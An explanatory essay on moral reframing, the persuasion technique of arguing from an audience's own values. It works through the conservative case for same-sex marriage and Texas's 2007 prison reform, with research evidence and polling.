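# Arguing for a cause from the other side's values

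## What it means to argue for a cause from the other side's values

Moral reframing is a persuasion technique in which an advocate appeals to an audience's own moral values to argue for a position the audience tends to oppose. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019), a review of the psychological research, introduces the idea with the standard example of same-sex marriage. An advocate can tell conservatives that "Gay Americans deserve equal rights", as supporters usually argue, or that "Gay Americans are proud and patriotic Americans". Both messages support the same law, but the first appeals to equality, which American liberals tend to stress, and the second appeals to patriotism, which conservatives tend to stress.

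Psychologists have tested the technique in experiments since about 2013, but the advice is much older. Feinberg and Willer take their epigraph from Blaise Pascal, who told persuaders to find out which principles a person accepts and then look for the connection between those principles and the matter at hand. People seldom do this unprompted. How to do it has recently become a practical question for people who warn of AI catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable disaster from advanced AI, including permanent loss of human control) and want American conservatives to take the warning seriously.

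The definition requires that the audience would not normally support the position and that the framing makes the position fit the audience's own moral values. A politician who tells conservatives that immigration pollutes the nation is using a moral frame but not reframing, because he appeals to a conservative value to support a position conservatives already lean towards. The technique can also be used with liberals, for example by arguing that they should accept a large military budget because the armed forces offer poor and minority recruits a chance to advance. The speaker does not have to share the value, and an argument can meet the definition without being a good one.

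### The steps of a reframed argument

Written out in full, a reframed argument has three steps.

1. The value premise: the audience holds a certain value, such as patriotism.
2. The linking premise: the cause serves that value.
3. The claim that no competing value, meaning another value of the same audience that counts against the cause, outweighs the first.

Speakers usually leave the third step unstated. The scheme resembles one from the study of argumentation. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), the computer scientist Bench-Capon describes the usual form of a practical argument, in which a speaker says that an action should be performed in certain circumstances because it would promote some good. An opponent can reply that the circumstances are not as described, that the action would not promote the good, or that a rival action would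 promote it too. The opponent can also deny that the supposed good is a good, or argue that a rival action would promote a different good that matters more.

The patriotic case for same-sex marriage can fail with a conservative listener at any of three steps. The value premise fails if he cares little for patriotism, perhaps because he is a libertarian who finds flag-waving tiresome or because his first loyalty is to his church. The linking premise is weaker than it looks, because the fact that gay Americans love their country does not show that the country should change its marriage law. The argument needs a further premise, perhaps that a nation owes its loyal members a place in its institutions. The listener can reject that premise, or notice that it sounds much like the equality argument he has already turned down. He can also reply that civil unions would honour these citizens just as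 well. Even if he accepts the value and the link, he may believe that marriage is a sacred bond between a man and a woman and that this matters more than national unity, in which case the argument fails at the third step.

An advocate has to repair these failures in different ways. The linking premise is usually factual, so evidence can support or refute it. Feinberg and Willer suspect that weak links explain some of the inconsistent experimental results. A message may fail to make a compelling case that the policy promotes the value, mention the value too faintly, or obscure it with other, non-moral arguments. They add that an appeal to a broad value can have the wrong scope. For American conservatives, they expect appeals to national pride to work better than appeals to loyalties wider than the nation, though both count as loyalty.

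Evidence helps much less with the third step. In Bench-Capon's example, one side wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side accepts the other's forecast and regards both equality and enterprise as good, so they disagree only about which matters more. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman, whose work underlies this approach, held that people cannot eliminate a value from such a conflict as they would a false proposition; they can only rank the values, as ICAR's *Values 1* summarises him.

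Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn that thought into a definition in *Value-based Argumentation*. Each argument promotes a value, and each audience has its own ranking of values. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's. For example, Sarah cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car, but this is no objection to the holiday if she would rather have the holiday. For a car enthusiast, the same fact defeats the argument for the holiday. Someone who reframes an argument therefore needs the listener to rank the value it appeals to above the opposing value. If a listener ranks patriotism and the sanctity of marriage equally, the arguments for and against the law defeat each other, and a listener who began as an opponent has no reason to change their mind.

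### Compromise, trades, interests and messengers

Moral reframing changes the argument for a policy without changing the policy itself. In a compromise, the advocate changes the policy to win support, for instance by settling for civil unions instead of marriage. Feinberg and Willer recommend reframing partly as an alternative to compromise, which they describe as the dominant model for building political consensus. Reframing is possible because people can agree on a proposal for different reasons, based on different values, a point the argumentation theorists Macagno and Walton discuss. Two voters can support the same marriage law, one because they value equality and the other because they value loyalty to their country, even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

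Vote trading also leaves the policy unchanged, but it doesn't change the other party's opinion. A senator who votes for a marriage bill in exchange for a colleague's vote on farm subsidies still thinks about marriage as he did before. An appeal to self-interest is closer to reframing, because it gives the listener a reason to favour the policy itself. For example, a hotel owner might be told that more weddings mean more bookings. But that reason depends on what he stands to gain, so it disappears if he sells the hotel.

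Moral reframing is hardest to distinguish from a change of spokesperson. If a retired general reads out the equality argument word for word, only the messenger has changed, so this is not moral reframing. But reframing can also affect who the audience thinks is speaking. Feinberg and Willer report research in which reframed environmental messages worked largely because conservative readers took the values in them as a sign that they came from a fellow conservative. They also doubt that reframing would work if the audience despised the messenger, for example if Donald Trump or the broadcaster Sean Hannity told liberals that the military helps the poor. So when a reframed message succeeds, listeners may have weighed the argument, or they may have just decided that the speaker was on their side.

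### Whether "it saves money" is a moral value

Arguments about cost are hard to classify because they can be heard in two ways. The listener may hear "this will lower your taxes", which appeals to self-interest, or "this gets the same result for less", which is a practical reason that belongs to neither side, since liberals do not prefer the more expensive of two equally effective programmes.

A conservative may hear it a third way, believing that public money belongs first to the people who earned it and that an official who wastes it wrongs them. Such a person would object to waste even in a state where he pays no tax. Psychologists have treated related attitudes as moral ones. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* added nine items on liberty to a standard moral questionnaire, six of them about economic and government liberty. One of the six states that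 people who succeed in business have a right to enjoy their wealth as they see fit. A person can hold this belief about rights even when it goes against his own financial interest.

A saving is therefore a moral reason only for people who also hold a certain belief about what government may do with other people's money. An advocate who quotes a budget figure to an audience with that belief is probably reframing. Quoting the same figure to an audience without it is ordinary cost-benefit argument, which may be persuasive but tests nothing about moral values. Non-moral arguments can also obscure a moral one, so a speech full of figures may lose the appeal that made thrift sound like a principle.

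### Moral foundations theory

To choose a value premise, an advocate has to know what the audience values. Most research on reframing identifies these values using moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first described in 2004. The theory holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns, five in its original form: care (preventing and relieving suffering), fairness (rights, justice and equal treatment), loyalty (duties to one's group), authority (respect for tradition and rank) and sanctity, or purity (protection of what is sacred or clean). In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they mainly protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations, because they bind people into groups and institutions.

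Researchers measure the foundations with a questionnaire. In one half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they judge right and wrong, such as whether someone did something disgusting. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with statements, such as that being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. Graham, Haidt and Nosek found in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) that liberals endorse care and fairness well above the other three, while conservatives endorse all five more equally.

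In the 2012 study, 2,212 American visitors to a research website answered some of the questions as themselves and others as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. The average relevance ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, were as follows.

| Foundation | Liberals, for themselves | Conservatives, for themselves | Guesses at a "typical conservative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.00 | 3.43 | 2.46 |
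| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.11 | 2.29 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.72 | 3.12 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | 3.41 |
| Sanctity | 2.33 | 3.02 | 3.38 |

The differences run in the direction the theory predicts, but they are smaller than people suppose. Conservatives, like liberals, rated care highest of the five, but participants guessed that conservatives' rating would be a point lower than it was. People across the spectrum exaggerated the differences, both for their own side and for the other, and liberals were the least accurate. A liberal advocate who relies on the stereotype is likely to appeal to patriotism and religion and to leave out an appeal to suffering that many conservatives would accept.

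*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports the same pattern in a more recent survey, of 375 Americans in 2018. Liberals averaged 3.7 on the individualizing foundations and 1.8 on the binding ones, while conservatives averaged 3.2 and 2.9. The two groups differ much more on the binding foundations than on the individualizing ones, and it is mostly liberals who give one set of values little weight. In this literature, "conservative values" are therefore mostly values that conservatives hold in addition to the ones they share with liberals.

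The fairness foundation has needed the most revision. It originally combined equal treatment with reward according to merit. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) split it into equality and proportionality after work in 25 populations. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that, on the revised questionnaire, liberals scored higher on care and equality, while conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality. An advocate can therefore appeal to conservatives' own idea of fairness, provided the argument concerns what people deserve.

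A more basic objection to the survey evidence is that the questionnaire records how people describe their own morality in the abstract, and they may judge actual cases differently. Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, asked British and American respondents to pick the worse of two concrete wrongs, such as a man lying about how many days he has taken off work or a man punishing his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Among Americans, the rankings of left and right correlated at 0.91. When a separate American sample compared the abstract items from the standard questionnaire in the same way, the correlation was only 0.37. The wrongs were deliberately unpolitical, so people who agree about them may still disagree about political issues such as marriage. Still, the result suggests that part of the moral gap between left and right is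 a difference in how people talk about morality. If so, a reframed argument may sometimes work by putting a shared concern into familiar words, rather than by appealing to a value that only one side holds.

### The strands of American conservatism

Averages for "conservatives" also hide differences among them. What conservatives want to conserve depends on the country. Feinberg and Willer note that conservatives in post-Soviet states often favour more regulation of the economy, because communism made a strong state the traditional order there. In the United States, conservatives are a coalition, and at least four strands matter for anyone choosing a value premise.

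Religious conservatives care above all about the sanctity of life, the family and the moral upbringing of children. Free-market conservatives put liberty, property and a small state first. The five foundations capture this strand poorly because none of them is liberty. For *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (2012), Iyer, Koleva and colleagues added a measure of liberty as a moral principle, expecting libertarians to endorse individual freedom at the expense of other moral concerns. Feinberg and Willer cite the work as evidence for a further foundation. National-security conservatives want military strength and an advantage over foreign rivals. Populists defend ordinary workers and the national culture against elites, among whom they count large corporations and credentialed experts. Donald Trump brought this strand to the front of the Republican Party in 2016.

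During the Cold War, opposition to communism gave the first three a common enemy in the Soviet Union, which was atheist, collectivist and armed. The groups disagree on other questions. Populists welcome tariffs as protection for factory towns, while free-market conservatives see them as taxes and government intrusion. Religious conservatives may want the state to restrict online pornography, and libertarians may answer that adults can decide for themselves. Larger defence budgets make it harder to keep promises of limited spending, and surveillance powers reassure some conservatives but alarm others who distrust federal agencies.

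Many people belong to more than one strand, so these conflicts also occur within a single listener. An advocate might win a churchgoing small-business owner's attention by talking about protecting children, then propose a new federal regulator to protect them. The advocate would then have appealed to one of the owner's values and raised a competing one in the same speech.

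## Same-sex marriage as a support for stable families

In August 1989 Andrew Sullivan, a junior editor at the American political magazine the *New Republic*, published *Here Comes The Groom*, an essay urging conservatives to support marriage for gay couples, which no country allowed at the time. Sullivan was gay, Catholic and conservative. He argued that marriage makes people more settled and responsible and that society would gain if gay people could marry too, and he said little about equal rights.

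According to The Advocate (2015), Sullivan first tried the conservative argument for same-sex marriage on a colleague, Fred Barnes, at a story meeting. He suggested that Barnes, as an evangelical Christian, should want everyone to settle down and get married. Everyone laughed, and the editor, Michael Kinsley, told Sullivan to write the piece. In *A Gay Marriage Success Story*, a column for the *Los Angeles Times*, Kinsley recalls an earlier source, a man from a conservative think tank who offered him such an article but never delivered it. Conservatives were then arguing that marriage civilised unruly young men, and this man thought it would be especially useful where both partners were men. Sullivan believed in the value he appealed to, but Kinsley was at least half joking. He admits that the magazine ran the essay partly to needle conservatives and that legal gay marriage seemed too remote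 to matter.

### Sullivan's four premises

Sullivan's essay began with a New York court ruling that a gay man could stay in his dead partner's rent-controlled apartment because he counted as family. Several cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, had created "domestic partnerships", which let unmarried couples register for some of the benefits of marriage. Sullivan argued from four premises that marriage would be simpler and more conservative than domestic partnership.

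1. Marriage steadies people and secures care for them and their children, so the state is right to favour it.
2. Gay relationships exist and will go on existing whatever the law does.
3. Marriage would do for gay couples what it does for other couples.
4. Domestic partnership is a looser rival to marriage, and it weakens marriage.

Sullivan's value premise was that the law should favour marriage because most people need help to keep their commitments. He described marriage as an anchor, though a weak one, in the chaos of sex and relationships, and he warned that the decline of the family had hurt the poor most. A conservative reader in 1989 would have agreed with nearly all of this.

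The other three premises make up the linking premise. For the second, Sullivan observed that even hardened conservatives knew gay people were a permanent minority that a civilised society could not persecute. He asked what anyone gained from laws that encouraged gay people's relationships to be unfaithful and insecure. For the third, he proposed offering gay couples the same bargain as other couples, in which society gives approval and legal advantages in return for a commitment that is hard to escape. During the AIDS epidemic, he also saw this as a public health measure, and he thought conservatives who deplored gay promiscuity should be the first to support it.

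He also answered the fear that gay marriage would make heterosexual marriage less attractive. He argued that it could do so only if it gave heterosexuals a real alternative, and they would not marry someone of their own sex just because the law allowed it. He thought it more likely that fewer gay people would force themselves into unhappy marriages with the other sex.

The fourth premise concerns domestic partnership, the alternative conservatives would get if they refused same-sex marriage. Its terms were so vague that an elderly woman and her live-in nurse might qualify, or two fraternity friends. Heterosexual couples could use it to collect benefits without taking on the duties of marriage. This premise is important to the argument because it gives conservatives who want to protect marriage a reason to oppose the compromise they might otherwise prefer.

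### What Rauch, Brooks and Cameron changed

The journalist Jonathan Rauch defended the first premise more fully in his book *Gay Marriage* (2004). Sullivan had listed raising children among several benefits of marriage. Rauch agreed that children are a central reason for marriage, but thought two other reasons were strong enough to justify it on their own. Marriage settles the young, especially young men, and it provides people with reliable carers. He illustrated the second reason with the example of Mrs Smith, who has a brain tumour and whose husband responds by leaving town, phoning now and then, and letting her sister deal with the doctors. Rauch argued that people forgive many adulterers and still regard them as husbands, but nobody would regard Mr Smith as one. If care is the core of marriage, two men can provide it as well as any other couple.

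Rauch also used this account to answer the question of polygamy. He argued that in a marriage of three or four people, each spouse can leave the nursing to the others, whereas two spouses have only each other to rely on. His evidence for the benefits of marriage is less secure. Married people are healthier and commit fewer crimes, but healthy and law-abiding people may also be more likely to marry. Rauch acknowledged this and replied that the health advantage remains when researchers compare similar people or follow the same people over time.

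Rauch did most to develop the fourth premise, in *Dire Straights* (2004), an article for the *Washington Monthly*. About two-thirds of American domestic-partner programmes already accepted heterosexual couples. Oakland, California, had tried to limit its programme to gay city workers until the state labour commissioner ruled that this was discrimination. A conservative might reply that the state should then offer gay couples nothing. Rauch thought that would be worse, because they would live together anyway, their neighbours would come to respect the arrangement, and cohabitation would become a respectable alternative to marriage for everyone. On his account, marriage would change whatever conservatives did, and they could choose only which change to make.

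David Brooks, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, treated fidelity as sacred, whereas Sullivan and Rauch had mostly written about its social uses. *God's Gay Marriage* (2003), in The Revealer, quotes the opening claim of his November 2003 column, that anyone with several sexual partners in a year is committing "spiritual suicide". Brooks also rejected the theory that men are savages who need women to tame them. In a passage that National Review reproduced, he called people moral creatures with souls who are able to make covenants. He presented same-sex marriage as a duty rather than something merely to permit, writing "We should insist on gay marriage" in a passage quoted at length in *Gay Marriage* (2003), a post on the Mormon blog Times and Seasons.

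That post came from the kind of listener Brooks wanted. He found the argument rather persuasive as social policy, but his church taught that all homosexual acts are sinful. He did not know whether it would regard a faithful gay couple as less sinful than a promiscuous gay man or as living in one long adulterous affair. He accepted fidelity as a value but still had a competing religious value to weigh against it.

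David Cameron, the British prime minister, brought the argument into government. He told his party's conference in 2011 that Conservatives believe in the ties that bind people together and that society is stronger when people make vows to one another. He concluded, "I support gay marriage because I'm a Conservative." He said the change was about equality and also about commitment, whereas Sullivan had almost dropped the equality argument. The think tank Policy Exchange then set out the case at length in a report. *The conservative case for gay marriage* (2012), on the UK Human Rights Blog, judged that report the best so far.

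Cameron was addressing his own party, so distrust of the messenger should have been a smaller obstacle than usual. Yet Porion records in *The Implementation of Same Sex Marriage in 2013* that Conservative MPs opposed the bill by 136 to 127 at its main vote in February 2013. It passed by 400 votes to 175 because Labour and the Liberal Democrats backed it. Porion also repeats a report that Cameron told an ally he would not have done it if he had known what it would be like. In the United States, the lawyer Theodore Olson, who had served in Republican administrations, made a similar case in 2010 while he was challenging California's ban in court.

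### The procreation objection

The fullest conservative reply was *What Is Marriage?*, an article published in late 2010 by the philosophers and political theorists Girgis, George and Anderson. They value stable families as much as Sullivan does but disagree with him about what marriage is, and they argue without appealing to religious authority.

On their "conjugal" view, marriage is a comprehensive union of two people, which must include a union of their bodies. They argue that two bodies unite only by working together towards a single biological purpose that neither can achieve alone, as the heart and lungs work together to keep one body alive. Reproduction is the only such purpose two adults can share, so in their view only a man and a woman can marry. The permanence and exclusivity of marriage make sense, they argue, because this kind of union is naturally suited to raising children.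 Two men who share a deep friendship and live together faithfully are therefore no more married than two devoted brothers would be.

The obvious difficulty is that infertile couples marry. Girgis and colleagues reply that an infertile man and woman still perform the kind of act that can produce a child. They compare such a couple to a baseball team that never wins but still plays baseball and practices to win. The law professor Kenji Yoshino objected in Slate that this ranks childless couples below others, since they fail at what the theory presents as the point of marriage. He also criticized a sentence in the article stating that children have only two parents, the biological mother and father. He argued that if adoptive parents are real parents, the biological link cannot be so central to the definition of marriage.

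Andrew Koppelman, another law professor who supports same-sex marriage, thought only half of this worked. He had earlier compared a sterile person's organs to an unloaded gun, which nobody would call suitable for shooting. Girgis and colleagues had replied that a gun gets its purpose from its user, while a stomach remains a stomach even when it cannot digest. On the legal blog Balkinization (2010), Koppelman accepted that George could answer the point about infertility, because on George's Aristotelian theory infertile couples completely achieve the object of marriage by forming a union of the procreative kind. He thought the question about parents was new and harder for George to answer.

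The theory is coherent for those who accept its account of natural purposes, but the main difficulty is persuading people to accept that account, and some conservatives did not. *How to Argue about Marriage*, in the religious journal First Things, describes a rival definition from the managing editor of *National Review*, who proposed that marriage is the fullest sharing of experience two people can have. Rauch had pointed out in his book that no society refuses marriage to the infertile or dissolves a marriage when no children arrive, so children cannot be the only reason for marriage.

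Evidence about stability does not answer this objection, which is a difficulty for anyone trying to persuade conservatives. A listener who holds the conjugal view can grant that a wedding would make a gay couple happier and more faithful and still deny that it would make them married. But Girgis and colleagues also make a prediction that facts can count against. Sullivan expected marriage to change gay couples, whereas they expect same-sex marriage to change how people understand marriage itself. They argue that if the law leads people to see marriage as essentially an emotional bond, people will see less reason for it to be permanent or exclusive, and heterosexual couples will take their vows less seriously.

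### Objections to the other premises

Some conservatives denied that gay relationships would go on regardless. Several academics thought that social disapproval steered "waverers" towards heterosexuality, the political theorist Diana Schaub explains in *Marriage Envy* (1996), a review of Sullivan's later book *Virtually Normal*. She noticed that this view oddly compliments homosexuality, since it assumes that many more people would choose it if the penalties were lighter. In *Gay Marriage Is Good for America*, published by Brookings, Rauch replied more bluntly to arguments for keeping gay people unmarried to stop heterosexuals from making bad decisions. He wondered how many heterosexuals would give up their own marriages for that purpose.

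The third premise met more resistance. Rauch relied on the political scientist James Q. Wilson's work on how marriage settles men, but Wilson did not believe the effect would extend to gay couples. *Here Comes the Groom*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises a 1996 debate in which Wilson complained that Sullivan assumed same-sex marriage would domesticate gay couples and leave heterosexuals largely unaffected, and that no modern society had tested either assumption.

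In *Virtually Normal*, Sullivan wrote that two men were more likely than a man and a woman to understand "the need for extramarital outlets", and that heterosexual couples might learn something from such openness. Schaub thought the passage undermined his whole project. Girgis and colleagues quoted it too, along with a 1980s study of 156 male couples, none of whom had stayed sexually exclusive for more than five years. Those couples could not marry, so the study doesn't show what effect marriage would have. But Sullivan's own remark was still a reason to doubt the monogamy he had promised conservatives.

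Girgis and colleagues countered the fourth premise with a different compromise. The state could let any two people who share a home, including widowed sisters or celibate monks, arrange hospital visits and inheritance, as long as it did not call them married or ask whether they slept together. This avoids the marriage-like status for couples that worried Rauch. But it would not stop cohabitation from becoming respectable, and it gives a gay couple none of the social expectations that, in Rauch's view, make marriage work. Sullivan thought even a generous substitute was inadequate. When Vermont created civil unions in 2000 with nearly all the legal rights of marriage, he called them pseudomarital in *State of the Union*.

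David Blankenhorn, who ran a research institute devoted to strengthening marriage, opposed gay marriage when he shared a platform with Rauch in 2004. He told Rauch he was living in a "dream world", according to *Can Gay Marriage Strengthen the American Family?* (2004), the Brookings summary of the event. Blankenhorn feared that marriage was losing its rules and that more children would grow up without a mother and a father. In 2012 he announced in the *New York Times* that he now accepted gay marriage. He still held his view of what children need, but he had concluded that the fight against gay marriage was doing nothing to strengthen marriage and that he would rather work with gay people who wanted to strengthen it too.

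### The objection from the left

Many gay activists disliked the argument because they thought marriage might indeed make gay people more conventional, and if so, they did not want it. A gay former restaurant critic recalls in *Down the Aisle, Slowly* (2008), on ArtsJournal, that he once mocked marriage as the broken-down cornerstone of "bourgeois stability", which is close to the reason Sullivan gave for recommending it.

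In 1989, a few months after Sullivan's essay, the lawyer Paula Ettelbrick argued in *Since When Is Marriage a Path to Liberation?* that marriage would push gay men and lesbians to imitate heterosexuals and would leave those who did not marry even further outside. She wanted the movement to seek recognition for many kinds of family, so that nobody's health insurance or hospital visits depended on being married. The literary scholar Michael Warner extended the argument in *The Trouble with Normal* (1999), writing that when the state honours some couples, it does so at the expense of everyone else, including single people and those whose sexual lives do not fit the pattern. Such views were common enough that Evan Wolfson, a lawyer for the couples suing for marriage in Hawaii, devoted most of *Crossing the Threshold* (1994) to answering gay and lesbian colleagues, and referred readers to his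 legal briefs for his reply to the state.

Sullivan had anticipated Warner's complaint in his 1989 essay. He wrote that he was grateful to the generation that had rebelled, but that most gay people now wanted to belong and, since AIDS, had needed to be responsible. This does not answer the complaint on behalf of those who want something else. Rauch addressed it more directly in *Dire Straights*. He argued that married people deserve special standing because they do something difficult for the good of the community, and that marriage cannot survive as a norm if it is one lifestyle among many. Warner agreed that marriage worked as a norm, but objected to it for that reason.

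The quarrel shows that moral reframing can harm people on the advocate's own side. Besides adding a reason for a policy that gay activists already supported, Sullivan's essay criticised domestic partnership, which many of them had worked to win, and implied that unmarried gay life was something to be cured. Brooks went further, writing that people should regard it as scandalous if two people in love did not want to marry.

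### The evidence since legalization

Wilson was right in 1996 that no society had tried same-sex marriage. The Netherlands legalized it in 2001 and Massachusetts in 2004, and the Supreme Court extended it to every American state in 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Because states legalized it in different years, researchers could compare those that already had with those that had not.

The broadest assessment is *Twenty Years of Legal Marriage for Same-Sex Couples in the United States* (2024), by Benjamin Karney and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles. They reviewed nearly a hundred studies and ran new analyses. After states legalized same-sex marriage, same-sex couples had more stable relationships, higher earnings and higher rates of home ownership. The researchers found no sign of harm to different-sex couples in rates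 of marriage, divorce or cohabitation.

This is good evidence against the prediction that heterosexual marriage would suffer, at least over two decades. Girgis and colleagues allowed for a delay, writing that norms would erode "if not immediately, then over time", and a slow change in what people think marriage means might not yet appear in the figures. But the longer the predicted harm fails to appear, the less reason a listener has to act on the prediction.

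The evidence on whether marriage makes gay couples more stable is favourable but harder to interpret. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld followed about 3,000 American couples and reported in 2014 that same-sex couples broke up more often than others mainly because fewer of them were married. Among married couples, he found no clear difference. Couples who marry are probably already more committed, so the comparison cannot show how much of their stability comes from marriage itself. Dutch government statistics on couples who married in 2005 run against the idea that men need wives to settle down. Ten years later, about 15 per cent of the male couples had divorced, against 18 per cent of different-sex couples and 30 per cent of female couples. On sexual exclusivity, however, Sullivan's critics have the stronger argument. Girgis and colleagues cite a San Francisco study, reported in the *New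 York Times* in 2010, in which many male couples had openly agreed to allow sex with other people.

Both sides have relied on studies of children that compared the wrong families. Girgis and colleagues cite research in which children did best with their own married parents. But the summary they quote compares those children with the children of single parents, stepfamilies and cohabiting couples, and leaves out children whom two women or two men had planned and raised together. In 2012 the sociologist Mark Regnerus reported worse outcomes among adults with a parent who had ever been in a same-sex relationship, but few of them had grown up in a stable same-sex household. In 2020 the economist Deni Mazrekaj and colleagues used Dutch population records to make a better comparison. Children whom same-sex couples had raised from birth did at least as well at school as other children, and somewhat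 better on tests. Part of the gap is explained by the same-sex parents' tendency to be richer and better educated, and nearly all of these couples were women.

Rauch's larger hope has not come true. At the Brookings event in 2004, he suggested that gay marriage might start a revival of marriage in general by restoring the idea that marriage is for everybody. The American marriage rate fell from 6.9 per 1,000 people in 2015 to 6.1 in 2023. Divorce also fell over those years, but it had been falling for decades, and nobody has shown that gay marriage affected either trend.

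The evidence for Sullivan's worry about rival institutions is mixed. France created a civil pact in 1999 largely with gay couples in mind, and heterosexual couples now make up more than nine in ten of those who sign one, much as he predicted. It is less clear that such arrangements draw people away from marriage. The Netherlands opened a registered partnership to all couples in 1998 and marriage to same-sex couples in 2001, and the economist Mircea Trandafir reported in 2014 that neither law had a significant effect on the overall marriage rate. The evidence therefore supports the modest version of Sullivan's argument, that marriage is good for gay couples and does others no harm, much more strongly than the claim that conservatives needed gay marriage to save marriage itself.

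### Republican opinion and the attempts to reverse *Obergefell*

When the polling firm Gallup first asked about same-sex marriage in 1996, 16 per cent of Republicans supported it. In both 2021 and 2022, 55 per cent did. In November 2022, 12 Republican senators voted for the Respect for Marriage Act, and in December 39 Republicans in the House of Representatives did too. The act became law that month. It requires the federal government and every state to recognise same-sex marriages that were legal where they took place, but it would not require states to perform them if the Supreme Court reversed *Obergefell*.

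Republican support for same-sex marriage then fell to 49 per cent in 2023, 46 per cent in 2024 and 41 per cent in May 2025. Democratic support was 88 per cent in that last poll, and the gap between the parties was the widest Gallup had recorded.

Opponents of the ruling became more active over the same period. Justice Clarence Thomas had written in 2022 that the Supreme Court should reconsider it. In January 2025 the Idaho House of Representatives passed a resolution asking the Court to do so, and legislators in several other states introduced similar ones. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the country, called for the ruling's reversal that June. Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk jailed in 2015 after refusing to issue marriage licences to gay couples, asked the Court to overturn the ruling. The justices declined to hear her case in November 2025.

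The fall in support does not show that Sullivan's linking premise was false. Researchers learned nothing about marriage between 2022 and 2025 that would explain it, and the RAND review, published during the decline, was favourable. Other causes are more plausible. Republicans may have come to associate gay marriage with disputes over transgender rights, or moderates may have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would lower the party's figure without anyone changing their mind. Gallup asks whether people support same-sex marriage but not why, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

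The earlier rise in support is no better evidence that the argument worked. Support also grew among Democrats and independents, who were mainly hearing about equality, and over the same years many more Americans learned that a friend or relative was gay. Sullivan's case surely convinced some Republicans, but we can't tell from the polls how many. Laboratory experiments, such as those on patriotic arguments for same-sex marriage, can at least isolate the effect of a message.

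Support for same-sex marriage among Republicans fell by 14 points in three years, even though it had been legal nationwide for a decade and had done no visible damage to other people's marriages. This decline counts against the hope that conservatives will defend a reform as they defend other traditions once they see it as an expression of their own values. According to a column in The Washington Times (2003), Sullivan's argument left his opponents three options: to accept gay marriage, to object to homosexuality itself on moral grounds, or to be incoherent. The Southern Baptists' resolution took the second, basing its objection on God's design for marriage and the family, which no finding about stable households can rebut.

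## Prison reform as fiscal responsibility and limited government

The conservative case for same-sex marriage faced a religious belief that evidence could not change. The linking premise in the conservative case for imprisoning fewer people is easier to check because it is mostly about money. It holds that prisons are expensive and that the state can keep the public just as safe for less. For decades, two competing values, public safety and the belief that criminals deserve their punishment, mattered more to Republicans than the expense. The best-known exception began in Texas, which was an unlikely place. Texas executes more people than any other state, and it added more than 100,000 prison cells between 1987 and 2000, according to *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (Dagan and Teles, 2015).

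### What Texas did in 2007

In January 2007 the office that forecasts Texas's prison population predicted that the state would need 17,000 more beds by 2012, at a cost of at least $2 billion. The prison agency asked for $523 million to build prisons and another $184 million to rent space in county jails. These figures are from *Justice Reinvestment in Texas* (2009), a progress report by the Council of State Governments Justice Center, which had advised the legislature. Conservatives usually give the $523 million as $527 million. *Conservatives Must Continue to Lead on Justice Reform*, by Brandon, Head and colleagues, treats the $2 billion as an additional cost, but the agency based its request on the same forecast, so the two sums probably overlap.

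Two years earlier the Republican speaker of the Texas House, Tom Craddick, had put Jerry Madden in charge of the committee on prisons and told him, "Don't build new prisons. They cost too much." Madden knew little about prisons, so he worked with John Whitmire, a Democratic senator who knew the subject well. Their advisers found three causes of the growth. Judges were sending more people to prison for breaking the terms of their probation, even though fewer people were on probation. The parole board was releasing fewer low-risk prisoners than its own guidelines recommended. And in 2003 the legislature had tried to save money by cutting drug and mental health treatment, so that by 2006 more than 2,000 people were waiting for a place.

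The Texas legislature turned down the new prisons and voted $241 million for alternatives. The largest item, $63.1 million, paid for 1,500 beds in locked treatment centres, mainly for people who had violated probation by using drugs. Another $28.7 million paid for short-term lockups, where people who broke the rules of probation or parole would spend about 60 days instead of going to prison. The rest went to outpatient treatment, halfway houses and treatment inside prisons. The Justice Center calculated a net saving of $443.9 million over two years by comparing what the legislature approved with what the agency had requested, so the state avoided a large increase in spending, which is easier than cutting existing spending.

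### Prison numbers and crime after the reforms

Over the next two years the prison population rose by 529, compared with the 5,141 forecasters had expected. The clearest change was in parole, with little change in probation. The parole board approved 31 per cent of cases in 2008, up from 26 per cent in 2006, and the number of parolees sent back to prison fell by about a quarter, from 9,875 to 7,444.

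Many of the new facilities had not opened by then. In January 2009 only 22 per cent of the lockup beds and 47 per cent of the locked treatment beds were in use, partly because too few contractors had bid and residents of Amarillo, El Paso and Austin had opposed treatment centres nearby. So some of the early success probably came from parole officials making different decisions, which cost the state very little.

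The forecast may also be wrong about what would have happened without the reforms. RealClearPolicy's *What If Texas Had Never Reformed Its Criminal Justice System?* (2016) compares Texas with neighbouring New Mexico, Oklahoma and Arkansas, which had made no major reforms of this kind and all increased incarceration. This supports the reformers' case, but only weakly, because three states are a small control group and each has its own laws and crime problems.

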